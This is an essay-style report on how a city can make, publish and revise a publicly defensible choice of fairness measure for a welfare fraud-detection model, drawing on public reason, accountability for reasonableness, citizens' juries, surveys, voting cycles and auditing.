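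The standard builds on the three goals that Whittlestone and colleagues set for public deliberation. The first, giving stakeholders a voice, includes articulating their interests "with rigour and respect". A city that has never asked claimants what an investigation is like can't do this, because it doesn't know which objections it has to answer. The second, compatibility with people's rights and entitlements, rules out some options however well the city argues for them. Whittlestone and colleagues accept an imperfect but publicly defensible resolution only within those limits. They don't expect it to end the argument, since they regard protest and contestation as unavoidable.

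### Defensible, correct, popular, lawful and disclosed

A defensible resolution is easy to confuse with several other things.

| | Fits the description but is not defensible | Defensible but does not fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | An official copies another city's threshold without knowing why, and it happens to be the best one | The council follows the best evidence available, and later research shows that it chose the wrong target |
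| Popular | Most residents want more investigations of group A because they dislike its members | The council spends money to spare honest claimants and explains why, but most residents would rather keep the money |
| Lawful | The city keeps the software's default threshold, which no law forbids | The city has good reasons and sound legal advice for its thresholds, but a court later rules against them |
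| Disclosed | The city publishes its code and threshold but no reasons | The city publishes its reasons and results but withholds warning signs that cheats could learn to avoid |

A majority vote looks democratic, but it is not enough to make a resolution publicly defensible. Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises a proposal to let members of the public vote on which personal features a model may use. Such a vote adds up preferences without requiring anyone to give reasons or respond to those of others. If 60 percent of residents voted to let the city use country of birth, the other 40 percent would learn that they had lost but would not be given a reason.

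Lawfulness alone does not make a resolution publicly defensible, partly because few people will sue over a ten-hour investigation. Georgetown Law (2026) argues in a report on government agencies that the prevailing model of legitimacy centres on courts and is no longer adequate. The report divides legitimacy and accountability into transparency and demystification, care and respect, and oversight. Care and respect matter for the city because investigators could follow a well-argued policy and still treat every claimant as a liar.

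Disclosure can leave people in a weaker position than it appears to. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that two popular ways to explain government algorithms promise to empower people but create problematic relationships of dependence. One is to publish information about the system, and the other is to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the result. For example, the city might tell a claimant that the model would not have flagged her if she had changed jobs once instead of three times. She would still need an expert to check this, and she would not know why the city judges people by how often they change jobs.

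### Public reason

John Rawls developed the idea of public reason to explain how citizens of a free society who disagree deeply about religion and morality can still justify to one another the laws that bind them all. He argued that on the most basic political questions, they should justify the use of power by appealing to values and evidence that all reasonable citizens could accept. Equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity are plausible examples, but a religious doctrine does not qualify, even if it is true. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund: even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, this would not permit a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

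Rawls was mainly concerned with constitutions and basic justice, so applying his idea to a fraud model extends it. An organisation is accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to that person and may face a penalty if the justification is inadequate. Binns extends Rawls's idea because calls for "algorithmic accountability" don't settle whose standards decide what is adequate. If the organisation's own standards prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if each person's standards prevail, anyone can block even an accurate and responsible system. Binns proposes that the organisation must account for its system in terms that all reasonable people could accept.

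This applies to factual claims as well as values. Binns mentions a European court case about sex and driving. Being a woman may correlate with responsible driving without causing it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a correlation justifies treating someone differently. If the city's model flags people who move house often, the city should therefore have evidence that moving leads to mistakes in claims, or explain why the correlation is enough.

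The test also limits the objections people can make. Binns imagines a tenant who loses the advantage his religion gave him with landlords when developers remove the bias from a scoring system. He can't object on public grounds, because his religion was never a good reason to favour him. Similarly, a resident of group B could object that 120 extra investigations of honest people help nobody, but not that people like her deserve less scrutiny than people in group A.

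Binns suggests that when an organisation can say only that a neural network produced the decision, people may conclude that the justification fails by default. Something similar happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud. Officials reportedly told families who challenged the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

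Binns argues that public reason is still needed after a democratic parliament has passed the laws, because legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and because making an organisation state its goals and limits can expose legal violations that nobody had noticed. The argument is convincing in the city's case, since the law left it a wide choice of thresholds.

A more serious objection is that public reason excludes some citizens' deepest reasons. Rawls replied in a 1997 essay that people may bring religious or other comprehensive views into political debate at any time, provided they also offer public reasons in due course. A councillor who believes that accusing the innocent is a sin can say so, and add that the state should not burden people who have done nothing wrong. This requirement hardly constrains her, because both reasons support the same threshold. It is harder on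 a resident whose faith forbids letting machines judge people, because the public reason he can offer, that officials should take personal responsibility for their suspicions, is only part of what he believes. Rawls's reply therefore works for most disputes about fairness measures, where people's views rarely depend on a doctrine that others reject, but less well for people who oppose the whole system on principle.

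### Accountability for reasonableness

Public reason describes which reasons count, but an organisation also needs a procedure for making and testing decisions. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin designed one for health care, where no system can afford every treatment patients reasonably want.

Some countries first tried to solve this problem by appointing national commissions to write principles for rationing, but the principles proved too general to settle real cases. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argues that people can more easily agree on a fair process. They disagree, for instance, about how much priority the worst off should get, and about whether many small benefits can outweigh one large benefit. They may still accept a decision if they know its grounds and can contest it. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*,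 set four conditions:

- **Publicity.** The organisation publishes its decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that "fair-minded" people, who want terms of cooperation they can justify to each other, would agree are relevant.
- **Appeal and revision.** People can challenge the decision, and the organisation can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement.** Someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other conditions.

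Public health systems in countries including Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom have used the accountability for reasonableness framework. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* describes a plan to assess English health commissioners with an audit tool based on the framework's four conditions, which gives auditors a precedent for checking them. One of the conditions, publicity, can require more than a document on a website. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* interprets it as a duty to "push" the message out to all parts of the public.

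Wong argues that fairness measures create the same kind of problem as rationing. It is mathematically impossible for a city to equalise every measure, just as a hospital with a limited budget cannot meet every reasonable claim. Under Wong's stricter version of the publicity condition, an organisation's choice of measure is illegitimate unless it explains in plain language what its system will do and to which groups. The city would therefore have to say that honest people in group A are four times as likely to face an investigation as honest people in group B, not just that its model "satisfies predictive parity".

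The relevance condition is the weakest of the four, because nobody has defined "fair-minded" very precisely. Daniels and Sabin compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules promote the game. Critics reply that this comparison gives no way to decide which reasons to admit. Wong therefore favours a replacement proposed by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, they judge each option by how acceptable it is to the people who find it least acceptable, and choose the option that does best on that measure. They can't override a vulnerable person's claim by appealing to overall efficiency.

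Badano's condition gives honest claimants in group A a stronger position, but it can also rule out fraud investigations altogether. Suppose equal false positive rates would cost the city €110,000, shared by 100,000 taxpayers. Each would lose €1.10, a weak complaint compared with a one-in-five risk of investigation. If the city stopped looking for fraud and lost €1,200 on each of the 700 bad claims, each taxpayer would still lose only €8.40, at least until more people began to cheat. Taken one person at a time, taxpayers' complaints would never justify an investigation. To avoid this conclusion, the city has to ask what the money would have paid for. If the lost €110,000 would have housed several homeless families, those families have a strong complaint too.

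Any procedure based on exchanging reasons may also favour articulate people. Wong acknowledges this risk in both versions of the relevance condition and suggests exploring the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea of admitting other kinds of communication, such as personal stories. A claimant might describe how her neighbours watched inspectors enter her flat, without drawing any general conclusion. An official or advocate can turn her story into the argument that home visits damage people's reputations even when inspectors find nothing, and the city then has to answer it.

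This reply succeeds only if someone looks for such stories and has enough influence to use them. Daniels discusses a study of two committees on new medical technologies. The cardiac committee had one lay member, who was less effective than the three on the cancer committee. A city that invites one claimant to a meeting full of officials has probably not given claimants much influence.

### What the organisation should publish

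Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that organisations publish what a system is for and how its design serves that purpose, so that the public can judge whether its use is justified. They object to counterfactual explanations for a reason that Pamuk's point about dependence doesn't cover. Such explanations concern one person's case, while unfairness between groups appears only in the pattern of many decisions. Their alternative, "design publicity", has four parts:

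| What the organisation shows | What the city would publish |
|---|---|
| **Value:** the system's goals and limits, and the reasons for them | The model should recover overpaid benefits without placing unreasonable burdens on honest people |
| **Translation:** how developers turned those goals into something measurable | A claim warrants investigation if the overpayment exceeds €100, and the fairness measure is the false positive rate |
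| **Performance:** how well the system meets its goals, and how anyone knows | The counts for each group, and how the city checked the claims that the model did not flag |
| **Consistency:** evidence that everyone faces the same rules | A record of each version of the model and each change of threshold |

Most of the hidden choices are made when a goal is translated into something a system can optimize. Loi and colleagues imagine a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Few people would guess this from the stated goal of preventing attacks. Once the vendor publishes these choices, security experts can object that missing a terrorist is far worse, and others can object to the fairness measure or to racial bias in the database.

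Loi and colleagues require the organisation to state its choices and grounds clearly enough for others to criticise them. It doesn't have to persuade everyone, and the public can later demand changes. Because a model's statistics reveal little about how people fare, as Narayanan argues, the city should also publish what happened after the model flagged someone, such as how long investigations took and how often the city wrongly stopped benefits.

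### A standard that an auditor can apply

These proposals overlap enough to combine into one list. A resolution that fails any of these conditions is not publicly defensible.

| Condition | The resolution fails if, for example |
|---|---|
| **Authority:** a person or body with the right to decide made the choice | A developer chose the measure and the council never knew |
| **Voice:** the organisation sought out the people affected and answered their main objections | The city consulted only its investigators |
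| **Publicity:** it published the choice, the reasons and the effects on each group in plain language | The city reported equal precision but left out the false positive rates |
| **Relevance:** people on the losing side could accept the reasons as relevant, and the evidence supports the factual claims | The city said that people in group A are dishonest by nature |
| **Rights:** the choice overrides nobody's entitlements | Investigators search homes without legal authority |
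| **Challenge:** people can contest a flag and the policy behind it, and either can change | Claimants can correct their files but nobody will reconsider the threshold |
| **Enforcement:** someone independent can make the organisation keep to the other conditions | The fraud department handles all complaints about itself |

The auditor can check all of these without choosing a theory of justice, although checking relevance and rights takes some judgement. Mökander and colleagues similarly say an audit can assess whether an organisation has identified, evaluated and communicated its trade-offs, but can't guarantee that the organisation has struck a justifiable balance.

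### Two justifications that both pass

Suppose the council has heard from claimants and taxpayers, and its lawyers have confirmed that two options are legal. The council could keep the current thresholds, which give equal precision, or raise the threshold for group A until the false positive rates are equal.

| | Equal precision (A / B) | Equal false positive rates (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% / 80% | 92% / 80% |
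| False positive rate | 20% / 5% | 5% / 5% |
| Detection rate | 80% / 80% | 55% / 80% |
| Honest people flagged | 100 / 40 | 25 / 40 |
| Bad claims found | 400 / 160 | 275 / 160 |

For equal precision, the council might publish this statement:

> An investigation should rest on equally reliable evidence in both groups. In each group, four in five flags are correct. But honest people face a one-in-five risk of being flagged in group A and a one-in-twenty risk in group B, because more claims in group A warrant investigation. The city confirmed this with random checks. To reduce the burden on honest people, investigators will begin with a letter that takes about an hour to answer. The council will reconsider if new checks no longer support the difference between the groups.

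For equal false positive rates, it might publish this one:

> Honest people should have the same risk of being flagged in either group. The city has raised the threshold for group A, so the risk is now one in twenty in both. This spares 75 honest people, but the city will miss 125 more bad claims, at a net cost of €110,000, and will catch a smaller share of the bad claims in group A than in group B. Some people in group B will also be investigated for scores that would not lead to an investigation in group A. The council accepts these drawbacks because an investigation burdens particular people who have done nothing wrong, while all taxpayers share the lost money. It will review the decision if the cost rises above €150,000.

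Both statements can pass, assuming the city also provides a way to appeal and independent oversight. In each, the city admits the worst effect of its choice and gives a reason the losing side could recognise as relevant. An honest claimant in group A can see why reliable evidence matters, even if she thinks her risk matters more. A taxpayer who would rather have the money can still see why the city wants to protect innocent people equally.

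The details in each statement matter as much as the choice of measure. If the council removed the random checks from the statement on equal precision, that statement would fail on relevance, because its claim about base rates could reflect only years of heavier scrutiny. The other statement would fail on publicity if it left out the 125 missed claims.

The standard also rules out some options. If the city equalised false positive rates at 20 percent, it couldn't justify its decision to the 120 additional honest people it would investigate without benefiting anyone. Nor could the council defend its present threshold merely by pointing out that other cities use the same software. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, similarly describes the relevance condition as narrowing the scope of controversy without eliminating it.

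The council must then choose between the remaining options. A vote is a reasonable way to do this, because each of these options has a justification that the losers could recognise. The council also does not have to claim that the losing option was unreasonable.

### Whether a clever official could justify anything

Two conflicting choices can both be publicly defensible, so a sceptic might suspect that a capable official could write a respectable reason for any choice, including a fairness measure picked only because the model already meets it.

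Some choices have no respectable reason, as the 20 percent option shows. A published reason also commits the city to more than the decision it was meant to support. If the council says that evidence should be equally reliable in both groups, it must act when precision in group A falls to 70 percent. If it then uses a different principle in its model for housing fraud, residents can ask why housing is different. An auditor can make such commitments harder to escape by asking the council in advance which results would change its mind. If the council can't name any, it probably hasn't given its real reason.

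None of this shows whether the officials were sincere. For an honest claimant, the quality of the reason may matter more than the motive, because a sound argument for the threshold remains sound when a self-interested official makes it. Motive still matters, because someone who adopted a principle for convenience is likely to drop it when it becomes inconvenient. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that the standard permits anything, but publication alone won't stop an organisation from choosing the most convenient of several defensible options.

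### When a fair procedure gives an unjust result

Loi and colleagues make the most far-reaching claim for procedure, arguing from Rawls that if an organisation has justified a system's design and uses it consistently, every resulting decision is procedurally just, including the mistaken ones. Rawls similarly held that if the rules of economic institutions are just and officials apply them impartially, the shares people end up with are also just.

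Consistency explains why an honest claimant can't demand an exemption just because the flag was a mistake in her case. At the time, the city couldn't tell her apart from others with the same score. Loi and colleagues give the example of a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery but skips the lottery for the head physician's son, which fails to show the other patients equal respect. The city would fail other claimants in the same way if it quietly cancelled an investigation because the claimant knew a councillor.

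But while their argument may justify investigating an honest claimant, it doesn't justify stopping her benefits after she has shown that her claim was correct. Appeals don't violate consistency if everyone can appeal on the same published grounds.

A properly followed procedure can also produce an unfair policy. Suppose the council hears everyone, publishes its reasons and then votes to let investigators visit homes without warning in group A but not in group B. Nunes and Rego (2013), in *Priority Setting in Health Care*, ask whether accountability for reasonableness is fair as well as legitimate, and propose a complement to it. Daniels and Sabin themselves answer that general considerations of justice, such as a ban on discrimination, limit what a fair process may decide. Whittlestone and colleagues' requirement to respect rights also sets such a limit. These limits rule out the home visits,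 but they have to come from outside the procedure, so procedure alone isn't enough.

It helps less when people disagree about the limits. Some will say that a one-in-five risk of investigation violates an honest person's rights, and others will call it an acceptable burden, like a random tax audit. The council can decide what the city will do, and a court may decide what the law permits, but neither decision proves which side is right. An auditor who finds that the resolution meets every condition should therefore report that it is publicly defensible, not that it is just. A claimant in group A can accept that the council had the right to decide and still campaign to reverse its decision.

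## Making, recording and revising the decision

When several options are publicly defensible, someone still has to choose one, in a way that an auditor can check afterwards. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the person or body that will decide, and say where its authority comes from.
2. Set out the feasible options, with the consequences of each in numbers of people.
3. Hear the people affected.
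4. Decide.
5. Publish the decision and the reasons for it.
6. Open a route of appeal against individual flags and against the policy.
7. Set a date for review, and list the results that would bring it forward.

Part of this is already common practice. Mökander and colleagues found that the auditing frameworks they reviewed converge on a form of impact assessment, which the Information Accountability Foundation summarised in eight steps in 2019. An organisation describes the system's purpose, defines the standards for judging it, discloses the process, assesses the impact on people, evaluates whether the benefits justify the system, determines how reliable, safe and transparent it is, documents the results, and re-evaluates periodically.

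These steps give the city most of what it needs for the options, the published reasons and the review. But none of them names a decision-maker, requires a hearing or provides for appeals, so an organisation could complete all eight without speaking to any claimants.

The impact assessment also defines its standards before it measures any impact. This makes it harder to pick a standard that the system happens to meet, but the council also needs to know how a fairness measure would affect people before choosing it. The city can meet both needs by using two sets of data. Officials use last year's claims to estimate the likely effects of each option, and the council then fixes the measure, the tolerance and the threshold. The auditor tests the model on claims that arrive later, so nobody knows the test results when the council decides.

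### Options in numbers of people

Few councillors can picture a false positive rate, so the options paper should give numbers of people instead. Every option below changes only the threshold for group A, so group B still has 40 honest people flagged and 160 bad claims found.

| Option | Honest people flagged in group A | Bad claims found in group A | Net cost to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep equal precision (present threshold) | 100 | 400 | – |
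| Halve the wrong flags | 50 | 350 | €40,000 |
| Equalise false positive rates | 25 | 275 | €110,000 |
| Equalise flag rates | 10 | 190 | €192,000 |

The last option raises the threshold until the model flags 200 people in group A, the same number as in group B.

The paper should also include at least one option that does not use the model. According to NL Times, a Dutch commission complained that discussions of data-driven profiling tend to focus on isolated incidents and not on whether profiling is an appropriate method.

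### Ways of hearing people

| Form | Cost | Why people might accept its view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Low: a few fees and meetings | Its members know the subject and are independent | They rarely bear the consequences |
| Stakeholder committee | Moderate to high: the same people give many hours | Its members have a direct interest | The best-organised groups may dominate |
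| Citizens' jury | High: days of paid time, witnesses and facilitators | A cross-section of the public has heard the evidence | It may include few people the system affects |
| Survey | Low for each person | Many people answer | They answer quickly, about something unfamiliar |
| Elected body | Low, because it already meets | It has authority over people who disagree | A majority can neglect an unpopular group |

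For a public body, only the last of these normally has the authority to decide. The others advise, and they are good at finding out different things.

**Expert panels.** Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, convenes panels on ethical questions that existing rules leave open. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out one panel's advice on a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The five members were two academics, an ombudsman, a researcher from another ombudsman's office and an alderman from Tilburg. Algorithm Audit first consulted experts and people who had been through a re-examination. The panel then met once, in June 2023, and approved its advice two months later.

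The panel considered 17 variables. It accepted six, including age and missed appointments, and rejected eleven, including postcode, number of children and officials' ratings of a person's assertiveness. Its judgements depended heavily on what the city would do with a flag. Low literacy can stand in for ethnic origin, so the panel rejected it as a basis for strict checks, but it was more open to such variables if the city wanted to find people who needed help with their forms.

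This advice is specific and inexpensive, and another city could use it immediately. However, it was not binding, Rotterdam had not asked for it, and it came two years after the city stopped using the model. None of the five panel members is listed as a welfare recipient. The panel judged which information a model may use, which is easier to discuss in a day than how many honest people it may flag.

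**Stakeholder committees.** In the WeBuildAI study (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let stakeholders build the decision rule for a Pittsburgh charity that delivers donated food to other organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they would choose between recipients. The researchers combined the models' rankings with a Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. They reported that participants thought the models represented their beliefs, and that the combined rule improved how the charity distributed food.

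*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that people are more inclined to trust a tool when they understand how and why it uses certain data. The study is encouraging, but everyone involved wanted to get food to people who needed it, whereas honest claimants, fraud investigators and taxpayers have less in common. A city would also have to decide how much weight to give each group, which is itself a political choice.

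**Citizens' juries.** A citizens' jury brings together a cross-section of the public for several days to hear evidence, question witnesses and reach conclusions. RSA's *What is a citizens' jury?*, written for a 29-member jury on automated decisions, describes the process as a two-way conversation, unlike a consultation, which only asks people for their opinions.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two juries in Manchester and Coventry. The organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and also in how comfortable they were with automated decisions. Three outsiders checked the materials for bias. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. Jurors received £500 each plus £25 for expenses, so each jury cost £9,450 before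 the organisers had paid for a room, a witness or a facilitator.

The jurors considered three systems. The most accurate gave no explanation of its decisions, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third was in between on both. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients, but only nine chose it for recruitment and eight for criminal justice. The jurors had all heard the same week of evidence and still chose differently depending on the setting, so a city can't assume that a jury's verdict in one field applies to another.

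A council may not be able to rely on a jury's decision from another city. The Manchester and Coventry juries saw the same materials and had the same facilitators, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. With groups this small, chance may explain the difference, so a council should read the jurors' reasons as carefully as their votes.

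These juries had a clear way to influence practice, because their purpose was to inform guidance on explaining AI decisions and, according to HeRC, a health research centre, Britain's data protection regulator was among the funders. But they did not consider fairness measures.

**Surveys.** A survey reaches many more people than a jury for the same money. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI that would decide benefit claims faster but wrongly reject more of them. An earlier version, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), gives the basic payment as £1.60 per participant. At that rate, the 1,462 people in the British study cost about £2,340, roughly a quarter of what one jury's members received.

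In a representative American sample, people would on average accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get a decision one week sooner. But benefit claimants, a fifth of the sample, were less willing than others to let AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were. In the British study, they did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference.

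The city's council should take this as a warning, because most of its members are not claimants. If the city has about 100,000 adults and 2,000 claimants, a representative survey of 1,000 adults would include about 20 claimants. Their views would barely affect the average, and 20 answers are too few to report separately. The city should survey several hundred claimants and publish their answers next to everyone else's.

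Elected bodies can easily require an audit without deciding what counts as a pass, because requiring the audit is less controversial. New York's city council required bias audits of hiring tools and a public summary of the results, but it didn't decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, although it had clear authority to do so. A city agency later chose the measure, the selection-rate ratio, in its rules.

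The city could reasonably combine these forms. A panel of claimants could spend a few evenings working on the options, a survey could show how widely others share the panel's concerns, and the council could then decide. A jury is probably worth the expense when the city is considering whether to use prediction at all.

### What lay people prefer

Researchers have also tested which ideas of fairness people favour. The answers depend heavily on what participants are told and how they can respond.

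*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) examined how well people understand a dashboard that combines four fairness measures into one weighted score. In one of its test questions, the same results score 91 percent with one set of weights and 74 percent with another. If the city asked residents whether a "91 percent fair" model was acceptable, they would be judging a score that depends on weights they had not seen.

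What people are told about the groups also affects which system they prefer. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 85 people, most of them technically trained, rate systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they were told nothing about differences between the races, or were told that models trained on each race alone were equally accurate. When they were told that one race's model was 10 points more accurate, they gave the highest average rating to a system that kept this gap.

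Participants rated a system that was less accurate for one group above a system that raised that group's accuracy to the level of the other's, which would have left nobody worse off. The statistical evidence for this preference was weak. Participants may also have taken the gap as a sign that cancer was harder to detect in one group, and doubted a system that showed no gap. A council shouldn't read these ratings as support for leaving a group with worse care.

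In *I think this is fair*, 26 people with no expertise in AI paired fairness measures with personal features 128 times for a credit-rating model. None of them used statistical parity, which experts use often. They chose counterfactual fairness most, 31 times, and in 28 cases they designed their own measure, mostly by combining existing ones. For the most common pairings, they would tolerate deviations of 3 to 6 percent on average, which is stricter than the 10 or 20 percent experts often allow.

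The exercise did not make participants choose between a stricter limit and, for example, more refused loans, so their limits show what they would like but not what they would give up to get it. The sessions also took nearly two hours each, and nine participants said that understanding the measures took a lot of time and effort. The research company BritainThinks had a similar difficulty in its work on AI governance for the British government, where participants found it hard to be specific because they were not very familiar with complex uses of AI.

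Some disagreements about fairness are political. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of all political views approved of algorithms that treated groups evenly and condemned those that favoured privileged groups, but they disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as even treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as those that favoured privileged groups. For bail, the split was between racial minorities and the dominant racial group. Telling participants beforehand that the existing system was unjust made no difference.

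In a survey, the city could describe a higher threshold for group A as "the same risk for honest people in both groups" or as "a more lenient rule for group A". Both descriptions are accurate, but people would probably respond to them differently, because the first sounds like even treatment and the second like favouritism. A fair survey would test both wordings and report both results.

Lima and colleagues summarise older studies in which people's preferred definition of fairness varied with the setting. People preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions and equalised odds for predicting child maltreatment. For loans, they favoured decisions that took account of how likely each applicant was to repay. A city that wants its residents' views on fraud investigations will therefore have to ask them about that specific use, using its own numbers.

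### When a vote has no clear winner

Suppose the council has 45 members, who have read the options paper and split into three equal blocs over which measure should come first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 councillors | Equal false positive rates | Equal flag rates | Equal precision |
| 15 councillors | Equal precision | Equal false positive rates | Equal flag rates |
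| 15 councillors | Equal flag rates | Equal precision | Equal false positive rates |

When the councillors vote on two measures at a time, equal false positive rates beat equal flag rates, equal flag rates beat equal precision, and equal precision beats equal false positive rates, each time by 30 to 15. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

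The order of the votes then decides the result. If the council first compares false positive rates with flag rates, false positive rates win and then lose to precision. If it first compares flag rates with precision, flag rates win and then lose to false positive rates. The measure introduced last always wins, so a chair who knows the blocs can choose the outcome. Many legislatures vote on the existing policy last. Doing so here would keep equal precision, although two thirds of the councillors prefer equal flag rates.

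Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second, as in a Borda count, produces a tie, with 45 points for each measure. Removing an option breaks the circle, but the winner depends on which option is removed. Precision wins if equal flag rates are removed, and false positive rates win if precision is removed. If a lawyer or auditor rules out an option before the vote, the reason should therefore be public.

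The options paper may help resolve this. The three measures correspond to three thresholds for group A, at which the model flags 500, 300 or 200 people, with equal false positive rates in the middle. Councillors who care mainly about how many people face investigation would like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Only the third bloc does not fit this pattern, because it ranks the middle option last. If its members saw the numbers and moved equal false positive rates to second place, that measure would beat each of the others by 30 votes to 15.

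They might have good reasons not to. Someone could think that the groups should face equal scrutiny and that, failing this, equally strong evidence should lead to equal treatment. Equal false positive rates achieve neither aim. If the circle remains, the council should settle the voting rule before anyone knows whom it favours, and publish the result of every comparison. The council can then honestly say that it chose the measure by following its procedure, but not that a majority preferred this measure to every alternative.

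### A record for the city

Suppose instead that the councillors' preferences do line up along the threshold. Fourteen want to keep equal precision, 16 want to halve the wrong flags in group A, ten want equal false positive rates and five want equal flag rates. Halving the wrong flags then beats the present threshold by 31 to 14 and equal false positive rates by 30 to 15. The published record could be this short:

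| | |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | From 1 June 2027 the city will raise the threshold for group A, so that the model flags about 50 honest people there instead of 100. Reducing the false positive rate takes priority over equal precision, as long as sparing one honest person means missing no more than one bad claim. |
| **Decided by** | The city council, on 20 April 2027, after legal advice that this option is lawful. |
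| **Options** | Keep equal precision; halve the wrong flags; equalise false positive rates; equalise flag rates; select claims by lottery. The options paper gives the counts for each. |
| **Reasons** | A wrongful investigation burdens someone who has done nothing wrong, while all taxpayers share the cost of a missed claim. The council went no further because the next option would miss three more bad claims for each honest person it spared. |
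| **Who bears the cost** | Fifty honest people in group A and 40 in group B will still be flagged, and the risk in group A will be twice as high. Taxpayers will lose about €40,000. Some people in group B will face investigation for scores that would not lead to one in group A. |
| **Hearing** | Twelve claimants met four times, and 600 residents, half of them claimants, answered a survey. The claimants' panel preferred equal false positive rates. At its request, investigations will begin with a letter. |
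| **Dissent** | Fourteen councillors think the same score should have the same consequence for everyone. Fifteen think the council should have gone further to protect honest people in group A. |
| **Appeals** | Anyone flagged can ask the ombudsman to review the flag, and the investigation stops until the ombudsman replies. A petition with 200 signatures puts the policy back on the council's agenda. |
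| **Review** | By 20 April 2028, or earlier if the gap in false positive rates exceeds 9 points, if random checks move either group's base rate by more than 10 points, or if more than a third of appeals succeed. |

The record identifies who loses out and includes their argument, which makes it more useful to them than a statement that the council had "balanced all interests". It also includes a rule for how far the priority goes. Under that rule, if better data later let the city spare another 20 honest people in group A while missing only ten bad claims, officials would have to do so.

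The triggers for a review have to allow for chance. The council expects false positive rates of 10 percent in one group and 5 percent in the other, a gap of 5 points. With 500 honest people in one group and 800 in the other, chance alone could easily move that gap by about 3 points in either direction. A trigger at 6 points would often start a review because of chance alone, while one at 20 points would miss real problems.

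The city should publish the record where people will find it. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) calls public registration of algorithms the basis for proactive transparency and oversight. When the council revises its decision, it should add a new entry and keep the old one, so that residents can see which reasons changed.

### How the procedure fails

An organisation that has already seen its results can choose a measure that it passes. A manager who knew that the city's model passes on precision but fails on false positive rates could adopt equal precision as the standard and truthfully report a pass. Auditors can often detect this by checking whether the organisation adopted its measure after the test. Other signs are a report that gives only one measure, a standard that changes from year to year, and a combined score with unexplained weights.

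A council that studies forecasts before choosing isn't doing this, as long as it is really deciding how the city will treat people and the model is then tested on new claims. The difference is harder to see when the council keeps the current threshold, but an auditor can ask whether the city will still use the measure if the model fails it next year.

Consultation fails when it starts after officials have fixed the objective. The first rule in Tilburg University's *Handreiking voor niet discriminerende algoritmes*, a Dutch handbook on non-discriminating algorithms, is to involve affected groups from the start of development. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026), which presents a Dutch technical agreement on profiling, shows why with the example of an algorithm that flags people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers, although cash is more common in some cultures. People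 from those communities could explain this in the first week, but if developers hear it only after the model is finished, they might have to rebuild it.

One sign that consultation came too late is that officials ask claimants about thresholds or the wording of letters but not about the target or whether to use a model. Another is that officials can't name anything the consultation changed. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can wear participants out. An auditor should also check what happens when the people consulted object to the whole project, as some did in Amsterdam.

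Auditors have a conflict of interest when the organisation they audit also pays them, since they may lose the next contract if their report is harsh. Payment doesn't always prevent an adverse finding. The accounting firm PwC reported to the Dutch education ministry that fraud checks by the student finance agency had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). But a ministry under public pressure may want the truth about one of its agencies more than a company wants the truth about its own product.

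The auditor's contract is often a better guide to its independence than the fee. It is a bad sign if the client can edit the report or keep it secret, if the client alone chooses the tests, or if the auditor also sells the client advice on fixing the model. Mökander and colleagues suggest that a regulatory body oversee both auditors and system owners, and that both lose their licences when a system fails. Public bodies can also turn to an auditor they don't hire. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*, for example, examined how central government tries to avoid bias in its algorithms and whether it monitors their effects on people.

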